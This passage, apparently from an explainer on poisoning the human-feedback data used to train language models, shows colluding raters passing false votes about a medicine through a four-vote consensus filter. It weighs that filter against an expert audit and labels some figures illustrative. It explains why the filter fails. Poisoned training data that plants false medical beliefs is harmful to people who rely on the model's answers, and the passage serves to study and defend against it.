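| Rise in false claims about the medicine, in percentage points | 28 | 27 | 42 | 1 | At most 2 |

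The figures for votes follow from the assumptions, while those for the trained models are made up to show how the results might look.

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would adopt the filter, because it makes the data much more accurate and improves the model on general prompts. But it fails all four measures of the attack. Every false vote survives because the colluders supply the four matching votes that the rule requires. The filter also removes every honest correction, because the raters who share the misconception supply four matching votes too. On the medicine, the share of false votes rises from 80% to 100%.

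The audit fixes both problems with 788 checks, but only because the experts make no mistakes. The people who prepare the key should not also carry out the audit. If the same experts did both and shared the misconception about first aid, they would enter the honest corrections in the key as false votes and count removing those corrections as a success.
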